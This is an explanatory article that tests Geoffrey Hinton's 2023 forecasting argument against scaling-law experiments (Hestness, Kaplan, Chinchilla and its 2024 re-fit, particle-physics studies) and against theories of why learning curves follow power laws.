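# More Training Data, Faster Gains than Expected, and Five-Year Extrapolation in AI Forecasting

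## Hinton's argument and the three claims in it

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google and told the New York Times that he had changed his mind about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) might overtake people. Hinton had worked since 1972 on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills from data, and the chatbots of 2023 build on that work. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built a network that learned to recognise everyday objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

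According to *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023), companies such as Google and OpenAI began training networks on very large collections of digital text around 2018. Hinton thought the method was powerful but inferior to the way people handle language. His view shifted in 2022, when the same companies built systems using much larger amounts of data. He still thought the systems were inferior to the brain in some respects, but he now thought they were surpassing it in others, and that what goes on inside them might be "a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

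Two of Hinton's remarks were widely repeated. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him as having believed that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", a belief he no longer held. He also told Metz to compare AI five years ago with AI now, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". He gave no new date in either remark. The sentence linking his change of view to larger amounts of data is Metz's summary. Metz wrote that the two happened together, but did not say whether the data caused the improvement that impressed Hinton.

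Hinton has since given a shorter timeframe. In an interview on October 6, 2026, summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that perhaps one or two years remain to prepare regulation and safety testing if models keep improving quickly and start to help build their successors. He also described giving a GPT model an idea for an algorithm that he had thought of thirty years earlier. The model designed the experiment, ran the code and reported results within minutes, which would once have taken him a week.

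A month later, on November 11, Hinton said that he had been warning people that AI might outsmart them within ten years, and that he had then heard the safety researcher Paul Christiano talk of 18 months. "And that's terrifying," he added (Freedom Bunker, *That's Terrifying*, 2026). Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports from the same week of lectures in Toronto that Hinton now concedes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, is closer than he ever believed. Two days after his November 11 remarks, he briefed European heads of government at a summit in Dublin (Stanciuc, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, 2026).

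His latest dated statement is in Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, published on November 20. She paraphrases him as thinking that AI is close to "recursive self-improvement", in which systems develop the next version of themselves without human help. By then he had also signed a report with more than twenty other researchers. According to Xataka's *Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel y "padre" de la IA*, the signatories think that projects that now take people months could be fully automated by 2028. The five years in his 2023 rule also end in 2028.

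The 2023 argument contains three claims. The data claim is that neural networks keep learning more as their training data grow. The surprise claim is that recent gains came faster than informed people expected. The extrapolation claim is that change over the past five years is a guide to change over the next five. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, even though they sound like steps in one chain of reasoning. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what training does and how researchers measure the result.

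### How a network learns from text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and researchers measure training data in tokens. The model's parameters are adjustable numbers that together determine the probabilities, and large models have many billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random, so the model's predictions are random too.

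Training corrects the guesses in small steps. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model, given the first five words, assigns "Paris" a probability of 2 percent. The training program computes an error score, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which here is 3.9. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, and moves each one a little in that direction. After many such steps on other sentences, the model may give "Paris" a probability of 90 percent, for an error of 0.1. Nobody writes a rule about capitals into the system. Whatever the model has learned about France is stored in its parameters, which training adjusted to make text about France easier to predict.

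The average of these errors is the loss. A model with enough parameters can score well on its training text by memorising it, so researchers set some text aside and compute the held-out loss, which is the average error on data the model never saw in training. When people write that a model "learns more" from more data, the most precise meaning is usually that its held-out loss falls.

Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining, and it is the first and largest stage of training a model. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all these stages. For common designs, a rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with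 10 billion parameters that reads 1 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²² operations. More data therefore means more compute unless the developer shrinks the model, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether more data or more compute produced an improvement.

Users care whether a model can write a working program or answer a legal question, not what its loss is. Researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks given to each model. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score near its maximum, after which it can no longer measure progress. Loss and benchmark scores usually improve together, but a small fall in loss may leave one score unchanged and double another.

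The relation between data and loss often resembles a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Written as a formula,

L = E + A / D^α

where L is the held-out loss, D the number of training tokens, and A and α constants that researchers fit to their measurements. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data removes: even a perfect predictor can't know which of several sensible words a writer will choose next. A fitted formula of this kind, whether it predicts loss from data, parameters or compute, is a scaling law.

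The table uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. In the table, the irreducible loss is 1.70, and every tenfold increase in tokens cuts the remaining loss by 20 percent, which corresponds to an α of about 0.1.

| Training tokens | Reducible part of the loss | Held-out loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 100 billion | 0.80 | 2.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.64 | 2.34 | 0.16 |
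| 10 trillion | 0.51 | 2.21 | 0.13 |

On logarithmic axes, the reducible part falls along a straight line, which is why people are tempted to extend such laws. But each further gain takes much more data. The first 90 billion extra tokens brought an improvement of 0.20, and the last 9 trillion brought 0.13. The formula doesn't include time, but it implies that halving the reducible part from any point on the line takes about 1,300 times as much data.

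### Why the claims can fail separately

The data claim can be true without the surprise claim. Someone who knew the irreducible loss and had measured the first two rows of the table could have computed the fourth, and would not have been surprised by the result. Surprise depends as much on what a person expected as on what happened, so even a perfectly regular process can surprise someone who has not been tracking it.

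AI can also improve faster than expected without more training data. Engineers may find a better network design, add reinforcement learning, or let a finished model reason longer before it answers, which uses more inference compute (the computation that goes into answering) but needs no new training text. Observers who see only the product are just as surprised whatever the cause. Hinton's account doesn't separate these causes, and nobody could have separated them using the 2022 systems alone, since developers had been changing several of them at once.

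Forecasting from a scaling law also requires an estimate of how fast the inputs will grow. Suppose that developers raise their data a hundredfold in five years, from 10 billion tokens to 1 trillion. The reducible loss in the table falls from 1.00 to 0.64. Propagating that difference forwards, taken literally, means subtracting another 0.36, which gives 0.28. But if data grow another hundredfold, the law gives 0.41. If text or money runs short and data grow only tenfold, it gives 0.51, and if data stop growing, the loss stays at 0.64. The law holds exactly in all three cases, but the projection of 0.28 is wrong in each.

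Projection can err in the other direction too. Suppose an ability doubled every year for five years, growing from 1 to 32 on some scale. Adding the same difference again gives 63, while repeating the ratio gives 1,024. Hinton doesn't specify which quantity to project or whether to repeat the difference or the ratio, so until someone supplies both, the extrapolation claim is closer to an attitude than to a prediction. He was speaking in a newspaper interview and perhaps never meant it as more. The attitude still affects what people expect in 2028, and it can be made exact enough to check. The claim could also turn out right for reasons unrelated to data, if some other input drives progress instead as the text runs out.

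Surprise and extrapolation are even in some tension. A person who expected a 30-to-50-year wait and then saw the field move much faster has learned that his old way of forecasting was bad, but this doesn't prove that a straight line is better. If he has corrected his estimate properly, he should expect his next forecast to be too fast as easily as too slow. Only a run of surprises in the same direction would show that the correction had been too small.

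### What an expert's change of mind can show

Hinton's reversal carries weight. He had spent a career trying to make networks more capable and had placed human-level AI decades off, but he told Metz that a part of him now regretted his life's work. That is an uncomfortable admission for a scientist and hard to read as salesmanship. He also understands how the systems work, so his surprise at what they did is informative about them. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, similarly told an interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that progress towards his early goal of understanding intelligence and building intelligent machines had gone "beyond our expectations".

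This kind of agreement is weaker evidence than the number of people who agree suggests. Hinton and Bengio watched the same systems from similar positions, so their surprise has largely one cause. The 18-month figure that alarmed Hinton in November 2026 came from Christiano, so counting both men as evidence for short timelines counts some of the evidence twice. Newspapers also seldom report on eminent researchers whose expectations proved about right, so surprised researchers are overrepresented in the coverage. And knowing how networks learn doesn't make someone good at predicting when they will be able to do something. Critics support this point with Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

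Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the general version of this complaint in September 2026 while attacking Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying, "All of his predictions have been wrong." According to a Bengali report in Ajker Patrika on an interview Hinton gave to the Guardian, Huang also argued that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied in the interview that he was not predicting specific events. He said that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that he uses the figure to convey that the danger is serious even if its exact size is unknown. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he had conceded a little earlier that experts are guessing at the odds.

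Huang is right about where the number comes from, but a claim about "all" his predictions would need a list of them, scored for accuracy. Huang also had a financial interest, since his company sold the chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Hinton's reply supports caution, but it does less to support the 2023 argument, because propagating a difference forwards is a prediction about the pace of progress, which can be wrong in a way that a warning cannot.

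So the three claims need evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. The cleanest test of the data claim is a controlled experiment that trains many models differing only in the number of tokens they read, and checks whether held-out loss keeps falling. Theory can help predict when it should. Tests of knowledge and skills are then needed to show that a lower loss brings abilities people would recognise, and the history of deployed systems is needed to show how much of their improvement came from data. If the loss levelled off well above the irreducible loss, or if most of the gain in real products came from something other than data, the claim would be doubtful even though the products had improved.

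People who know how things turned out tend to misremember what they expected, so their recollections are poor evidence of whether gains came faster than expected. Testing the claim requires forecasts written in advance, with dates and probabilities, and later compared with the outcome. Surveys of experts taken before the event can also show whether the surprise was widespread or limited to a few well-known people.

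The best way to test the extrapolation claim is to check how often earlier projections that used the same kind of rule held over five years, including those that people stopped quoting because they failed. Whether this projection will hold also depends on the supply of text, chips, electricity and money, since a trend that relied on a hundredfold increase in inputs needs another hundredfold increase to repeat.

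## Controlled experiments: how error falls as training data grow

To test the data claim directly, researchers take a large collection of text, images or speech, set part of it aside for testing, and divide the rest into random subsets, each about twice as large as the one before. They train a new network on each subset, measure its error on the test data, and plot the error against the amount of training data to get a learning curve. Random selection keeps the mix of material similar across subsets, so that only the amount changes.

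It is less obvious whether to use the same network at every data size. If researchers do, a small network may run out of capacity as the data grow, and the curve then flattens mainly because of the network. If they instead search for the best network and training settings at each size, the curve better reflects how much the data help, but a poor search at one end of the range will distort it. Researchers have used both designs, and in the field's best-known disagreement, one group attributed the discrepancy partly to a setting that the other had left fixed.

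### Early learning curves

In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill used subsets of a billion-word collection to train programs to choose the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) judged from Banko and Brill's published results that the average error appeared to fall as a power law in the amount of training data.

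Chen Sun and colleagues studied this question in 2017 using 300 million images, and concluded that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues found that conclusion curious, because a logarithmic rule is not a power law. Each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy under a logarithmic rule, but removes the same fraction of the remaining error under a power law. The two rules can describe the same measurements almost equally well and still give very different forecasts. Suppose the error starts at 40 percent and the first tenfold increase brings it to 30. After the second, the logarithmic rule gives 20 percent and the power law 22.5, a gap that is hard to detect in a noisy experiment. After the fourth, the logarithmic rule gives zero and the power law about 13 percent.

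Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether the power law was general by running the same experiment in four fields, using about 50 years of processor time. In each field they trained some of the best network designs of the time on subsets of data whose sizes spanned two or three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best model size as the data grew. Error followed a power law in every field, but the exponents differed widely. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents, assuming the straight line continues.

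| Task | Training data | Error measured | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 1 to 800 images in each of 1,000 classes | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Transcribing speech | Up to 11,940 hours | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | Up to 4.5 million sentence pairs | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 225 times |
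| Predicting the next character | 0.01 to 4 percent of a billion-word collection | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1 to 40 percent of the same collection | Loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The rows use different error measures, so they are only roughly comparable, but more data helped much more with photographs than with text. Ten times as many photographs halved the error, while ten times as much text lowered the word-prediction loss by about 14 percent. Hinton's argument is about language models, and language had the shallowest curves.

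Changing the network hardly affected the slopes. Two different designs for word prediction had almost exactly the same exponent, though one was a little worse at every data size. For character prediction, a different training algorithm lowered the whole error curve by about 5 percent. At that curve's exponent, roughly 70 percent more text would have had the same effect. Someone who saw only the improved product couldn't have told whether the algorithm or the amount of text had changed.

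Hestness and colleagues also divided the learning curve into three regions. In the first, a network has too little data to do better than guessing. Their image networks stayed there until they had roughly 25 photographs of each kind of object, so a researcher who stopped at 10 might have concluded that more data was useless. In the second, the power-law region, error falls predictably as data grow. In the third, error levels off at a floor set by unpredictability in the data and flaws such as mislabelled examples. The team reached this floor only in toy problems, not in the four real applications.

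The curves bent away from the straight line near the top of some ranges, at 10 percent of the text collection for the word models and 2 percent for the character models. When the researchers adjusted the training settings for the larger runs, most of the bend usually went away. Larger networks on larger datasets are harder to train well, and a badly tuned run can look just like a limit on how much more data can help.

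A network's small size can also produce a false floor. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours, while much larger networks went on improving. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) studied this interaction in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They used six image collections and three text collections, halved the data up to six times, and quartered the number of parameters up to six times or more. Adding data to a fixed network reduced the error until it settled at a level determined by the network's size, and enlarging the network with the data fixed reduced the error until it settled at a level determined by the amount of data. After they added a correction for the guessing region, a formula with one term for data, one for model size and a constant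 floor captured both effects.

They then fitted the formula to networks with at most one-sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most one-eighth of the data, and used it to predict the error for larger networks and datasets. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs, and 0.5 percent on a collection of 100 million words. This is good evidence that learning curves can support a forecast, but the forecast covered only an eightfold increase in data, and a five-year projection usually has to assume much more growth.

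### Kaplan, Chinchilla and how to spend a budget

The experiments that most influenced the industry came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots. They used about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had approved. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one fairly large network on subsets from 22 million tokens upwards, stopping each run when the held-out loss ceased to fall, to keep memorisation from raising it. The loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.095. Doubling the text cut the loss by 6 percent, and increasing it tenfold cut the loss by about 20 percent.

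The researchers' formula relating loss to the amount of training data did not include a minimum loss. They knew that loss must flatten out somewhere above zero, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar power laws for the number of parameters and for training compute. Compute is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. With a hundred times the compute, a developer would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text.

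Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on 300 billion tokens. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia reached 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. Over about two years, the largest language models grew threefold while the amount of training text stayed about the same.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, argued that this was a mistake. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

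- They trained each of several model sizes for four different lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the bottom of the resulting valley in the loss.
- They fitted a single formula for loss to all the final results.

All three methods gave exponents close to 0.5 for both parameters and tokens. With a hundred times the compute, the model should therefore be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text. At Gopher's scale, this means about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher was trained on roughly one and GPT-3 on fewer than two.

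The team tested the conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on nearly five times as much text. It predicted text better on all 19 parts of a public test collection and did better on most benchmarks. However, Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm that improves results by itself, and a larger training set is more likely to contain some of the test text. There were also only two runs at that scale. The team ran a smaller comparison as well, using 10²¹ operations per model. For that amount of compute, Kaplan's rule gave a best model size of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the new rule gave about 2.9 billion. The team trained one model close to each size, with the same general shape, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

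Chinchilla appeared in March 2022, the year Hinton's view shifted. It is the clearest public demonstration from that period that models had lacked training text rather than size.

### Why two careful teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the small steps near the end of a run reduce the loss further. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same schedule, which lasted for about 130 billion tokens, and used the loss partway through to represent shorter runs. But a model partway through such a schedule hasn't yet taken the small final steps, so its loss is higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there.

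On this account, the partway readings made large models look worse than they were, especially at small budgets, because a larger model gets fewer tokens for the same budget. The best model size for a small budget therefore seemed smaller than it was, which made the best size seem to grow faster with budget than it did. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the choice of schedule made little difference once training had converged, but they advised stopping well before convergence, where the schedule could matter more.

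The teams also worked at different scales. Many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly, so a straight line fitted to small models mispredicts the best size for large ones.

The two teams also counted parameters differently. A language model contains a table with a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their count because the curves looked cleaner without it, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The table adds little to the total for a large model, but one of Kaplan's smallest networks had about 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. Between that network and one with 1.5 billion parameters, size grows about 3,750-fold on Kaplan's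 count and about 230-fold on Hoffmann's. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to the omission of the table, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models.

Later work has mostly supported the equal split. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) cites two other groups that found roughly proportional growth in parameters and tokens. One of them also found that better text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter, so the best ratio is not fixed at 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may train a small model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

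The two teams agreed that loss falls as data grow but disagreed about how much text is worth training on. Differences in how they ran and analysed their experiments changed the answer by a large factor. A forecast of how much text companies would want in 2025, based on the 2020 exponents, would have been far too low.

### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gives the formula that most later work uses:

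L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

As before, L is the loss, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. N is the number of parameters. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. A and B set the scale of the terms and have no meaning on their own. Why the terms should be power laws is a question for theory.

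All of the team's runs used less than one full pass of the text, so the models were always scored on tokens they had not yet trained on. The researchers could therefore use training loss as a stand-in for held-out loss. For the same reason, the formula covers only fresh text, and repeated text needs separate experiments.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 0.3 trillion tokens, about the amount used to train GPT-3 and Gopher, the data term B / D^β is about 410.7 / 1,635, or 0.25. With 3 trillion tokens it is 0.13, and with 30 trillion it is 0.07. Each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52, which reduces it by a little under half.

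Progress along a scaling law is steady in the sense that multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the data term by the same proportion, so the absolute gains shrink. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and takes 2.7 trillion extra tokens, while the second lowers it by 0.06 and takes 27 trillion. A developer who adds the same amount of text every year would see progress fade, and even one who multiplies the text every year would see smaller and smaller reductions in loss. The proportional rule applies only to the data term. The total loss also includes a floor and a term for model size, which adding text does not change.

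The formula also explains Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, which raises the size term from 0.05 to 0.08, but it was trained on nearly five times as much text, which lowers the data term from 0.25 to 0.16. The total falls from 1.99 to 1.94.

The third method's published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, noticed that the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original measurements were not public, so the team recovered 240 of them from a chart in the paper by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, to within about 0.01. They then fitted the same formula to the recovered data.

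They found two faults. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the strangely narrow error margins. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had made fewer than 500.

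The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla.

| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 constants | Total loss, 2022 constants | Data term, 2024 re-fit | Total loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 trillion | 0.25 | 2.02 | 0.13 | 2.03 |
| 3 trillion | 0.13 | 1.91 | 0.06 | 1.96 |
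| 30 trillion | 0.07 | 1.84 | 0.02 | 1.92 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.90 |

At 0.3 trillion tokens, within the range of the experiments, the total losses predicted by the two sets of constants differ by less than 0.01. At 30 trillion, 60 times the length of the longest run, they differ by 0.08, which is more than the gain the 2022 constants predict from going from 3 to 30 trillion tokens. The re-fit has a steeper exponent, so each tenfold increase in data removes 57 percent of the data term instead of 48 percent. But it leaves less to gain from more text, because its floor accounts for more of the present loss. Beyond 3 trillion tokens, unlimited text would lower the loss by another 0.13 under the 2022 constants and by only 0.06 under the re-fit.

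The re-fit is better supported because it matches the recovered measurements more closely and agrees with the other two methods. It also has sizeable error margins, with a standard error of 0.02 on β and 1,293 on B, which is more than half of B itself. The floor is the hardest part to estimate because no trained language model has reached it. Researchers infer it from a slight bend in the curve, and a small change in the bend changes the estimate a lot. A difference of 0.06 in loss may also matter more or less than it sounds, depending on which skills come with it, and researchers have to test those skills to find out.

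### The same experiment on particle physics

Two physics studies from 2026 found learning curves of very different shapes, including clear plateaus, which the language experiments have not reached.

Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to predict the squared amplitude of a particle collision, which physicists need to calculate how likely the collision is to produce a given result. Exact calculation is slow, so a fast and accurate substitute is valuable. Because the answers contain almost no noise, the lowest achievable error should be close to zero. As the training set for one collision process grew from 10 examples to about a million, the error of their largest simple network followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.9. Ten times as many examples therefore cut the error about 85-fold, a far larger reduction than any found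 in language modeling.

Amram, Faroughy and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation*, found almost the opposite. They used a network built like a language model, but its tokens stood for particles in jets, the sprays of particles that come out of proton collisions. The network had to predict the next particle. They trained it on real records of some 180 million jets from an experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, using eight data sizes between 6.4 million and 8.1 billion tokens.

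A power law with a steep exponent of 0.74 fitted the results, but the fit depended heavily on one point, the smallest data set. The loss fell by about 0.38 over the whole range, and nearly all of that fall came between the smallest data set and the next one, at 35 million tokens. The remaining 230-fold increase in data lowered the loss by only about 0.04. At some data sizes, runs that differed only in their random selection of files varied by almost that much. The researchers also had to fix the curve's floor at the lowest loss they had measured, because the fitting procedure would otherwise have put it above their best result. They acknowledge that the evidence for data scaling is weak.

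To explain the early plateau, they compared how much could be learned from each kind of data. With their vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 10.4. The floor was about 7.2, so training could remove only 3.2 units. Chinchilla's vocabulary was almost the same size, but the estimated floor for text was 1.69, which leaves 8.7 units to remove. A loss at the floor is equivalent to choosing among about 1,330 equally likely next tokens for jets and about 5 for text. Training on even the smallest jet data set captured 88 percent of what could be learned.

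Amram and colleagues suggest several reasons for the plateau: the physics is partly random, ordinary jets make up about 99.5 percent of the collection, and listing the particles by momentum hides the order in which they arose. These explanations are plausible but untested. They also note that networks that classify jets, instead of generating them, have kept improving over many orders of magnitude, so the plateau may be due more to the task than to the data.

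A plateau can also be a false alarm, as it was for Hestness and colleagues. An earlier study of collision amplitudes had found that networks stopped improving once they had plenty of examples, so they seemed less useful than older methods for large data sets. Bahl and colleagues traced the plateau to the study's decision to stop training after 100 passes through the examples, which was too few for the largest sets. When they trained for longer on about 830,000 examples, the error kept falling.

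## Theory: why more data should help, and when it need not

Elementary statistics predicts that error falls much faster with more data than it does for text. The typical error in estimating a biased coin's chance of landing heads from n tosses is proportional to 1/√n, and the extra loss from predicting with that estimate shrinks as 1/n. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that much the same holds for almost any model with a fixed number of parameters and far more examples than parameters. At the 1/n rate, ten times as much text would remove 90 percent of the reducible loss. In the language experiments of Hestness, Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues, the estimated reduction is about 14 to 57 percent, depending on the experiment and the fit.

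Hutter, a researcher at DeepMind, suspects that such slow curves require data of unbounded complexity, where there is always more to learn no matter how many examples the learner has seen. Theorists disagree about why there is always more, and their explanations imply different limits.

### Filling in the space between examples

One explanation is geometric. Suppose a network learns to predict a flat's rent from its floor area. The prediction is easier if the training data contain a similar flat, so the error depends on the gap between neighbouring examples. With floor area alone, the examples lie along a line, and doubling their number halves the gaps. If the building's age matters too, the examples lie on a plane, and halving the gaps takes four times as many examples. With d measurements, it takes 2^d times as many. If the error is proportional to the gap, it therefore falls as D^(−1/d),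 where D is the number of examples. With ten measurements, the exponent is 0.1 in size, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives the classical result that, for noisy data, error falls as D^(−2s/(2s+d)), where s measures how smooth the relation is and d is the number of measurements. With s = 1, the exponent is −0.17 for ten measurements and −0.02 for a hundred.

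A photograph has millions of pixels, but pictures of one face differ mainly in lighting, angle and expression, so they fill only a small part of the space of possible images. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued that the dimension of this smaller set is what matters. If the number of pixels mattered instead, nothing could learn from photographs. According to Hutter, Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension in the network's second-to-last layer and used it in place of the number of inputs. This makes small exponents plausible, but the dimension is measured inside a trained network, so it is of little use for predicting the exponent before training.

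A related account, which Yasaman Bahri and colleagues helped develop, explains error in terms of patterns of different strength rather than gaps between examples. More data lets a simple model learn weaker patterns, and the remaining error comes from the patterns it still can't learn. In *Spectral Reach*, Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) looked for this in real networks by training language models on short stories and image models on next-pixel prediction. The models learned strong patterns before weaker ones, and larger models learned more of the weak ones. These results support the order of learning but don't show what sets the exponent.

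### Common things first, rare things later

Much of what a language model learns looks more like a long list of separate facts and skills than a smooth surface. Some of these come up constantly and others almost never. Hutter studied the simplest learner of this kind, a program that classifies words by memorising each one it meets. It fails only on new words, so its error is the probability that the next word is new. Eric Michaud and colleagues later applied the idea to skills, which they called quanta, and proposed that networks learn them in order of frequency.

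The power law follows in four steps.

1. Rank the items from most to least common, and let item k turn up with frequency c / k^(1+a), where a is above zero and c makes the frequencies add up to one.
2. After D samples, item k has turned up about cD / k^(1+a) times. Suppose that the learner needs m sightings to learn it.
3. The learner then knows every item for which cD / k^(1+a) is at least m. Solving for k gives K = (cD/m)^(1/(1+a)), so the number of known items grows as D^(1/(1+a)).
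4. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all items beyond K. That sum is about (c/a) × K^(−a), so the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)).

With a = 0.5, the number of known items grows as D^(2/3) and the remaining loss falls as D^(−1/3). With eight times as much data, the learner knows four times as many items and its remaining loss halves. The table shows the first few steps for a learner that needs to see an item only once to learn it.

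| Samples | Items learned | Chance that the next item is unfamiliar | Samples per newly learned item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 | 10.5% | |
| 8,000 | 211 | 5.3% | 44 |
| 64,000 | 843 | 2.6% | 88 |
| 512,000 | 3,374 | 1.3% | 177 |

Learning speeds up from row to row when measured by the number of known items and slows down when measured by loss, because the later items are more numerous but each comes up less often.

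This argument gives a power law only if the frequencies are unequal. If 1,000 items are all equally common, 37 percent are still unfamiliar after 1,000 samples, but only about 0.005 percent after 10,000. The unfamiliar share falls exponentially, so the learner soon has almost nothing left to learn. Hutter found that other distributions give other curves, some of which aren't power laws, so the argument doesn't show that the power law is universal.

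Word frequencies in real text roughly follow the kind of distribution the theory assumes, which makes it attractive. But its formula can fit very different measurements. Kaplan's data exponent of 0.095 requires a to be about 0.1, and the 2024 re-fit of Hoffmann's results requires about 0.6. Choosing a after seeing the curve therefore doesn't test the theory. A test would require listing and counting the facts and skills in a body of text, and there is no agreed way to do this.

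### What has to hold for learning to accumulate

In this model, learning is strictly cumulative. After an eightfold increase in data, the learner knows everything it knew before, plus three times as many new things. No sample does harm, and there is always another item to learn.

This holds only if the learner forgets nothing. Novikov also analyzes a version in which the learner can either learn or forget an item each time it encounters it. If the chance of learning is 90 percent and the chance of forgetting is 10 percent, the learner levels off at knowing 90 percent of the items, however long training lasts. The network must also have enough capacity for every new item, which is why experimenters enlarge it along with the data.

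More data helps only if it keeps adding items the learner has not seen. A second copy of the same text adds nothing for a learner that needs to see each item only once, and a finite collection eventually runs out of new items. The test must also resemble the training text. Average loss falls by three-quarters over the first three rows of the table, but a user who asks only about items ranked below 1,000 would notice no improvement.

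The model's strongest simplification is to treat the items as separate. Novikov acknowledges that it leaves out generalisation, the transfer of one skill to another, and interference between skills. Transfer would make learning faster than the formula predicts, while dependence between items can make it slower. For example, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) applies the same counting argument to the rules of an artificial grammar. The number of learned rules again grows as D^(1/(1+a)), but a correct answer needs several rules. A model that has the right rule 90 percent of the time gets only 66 percent of answers right when each answer needs four rules.

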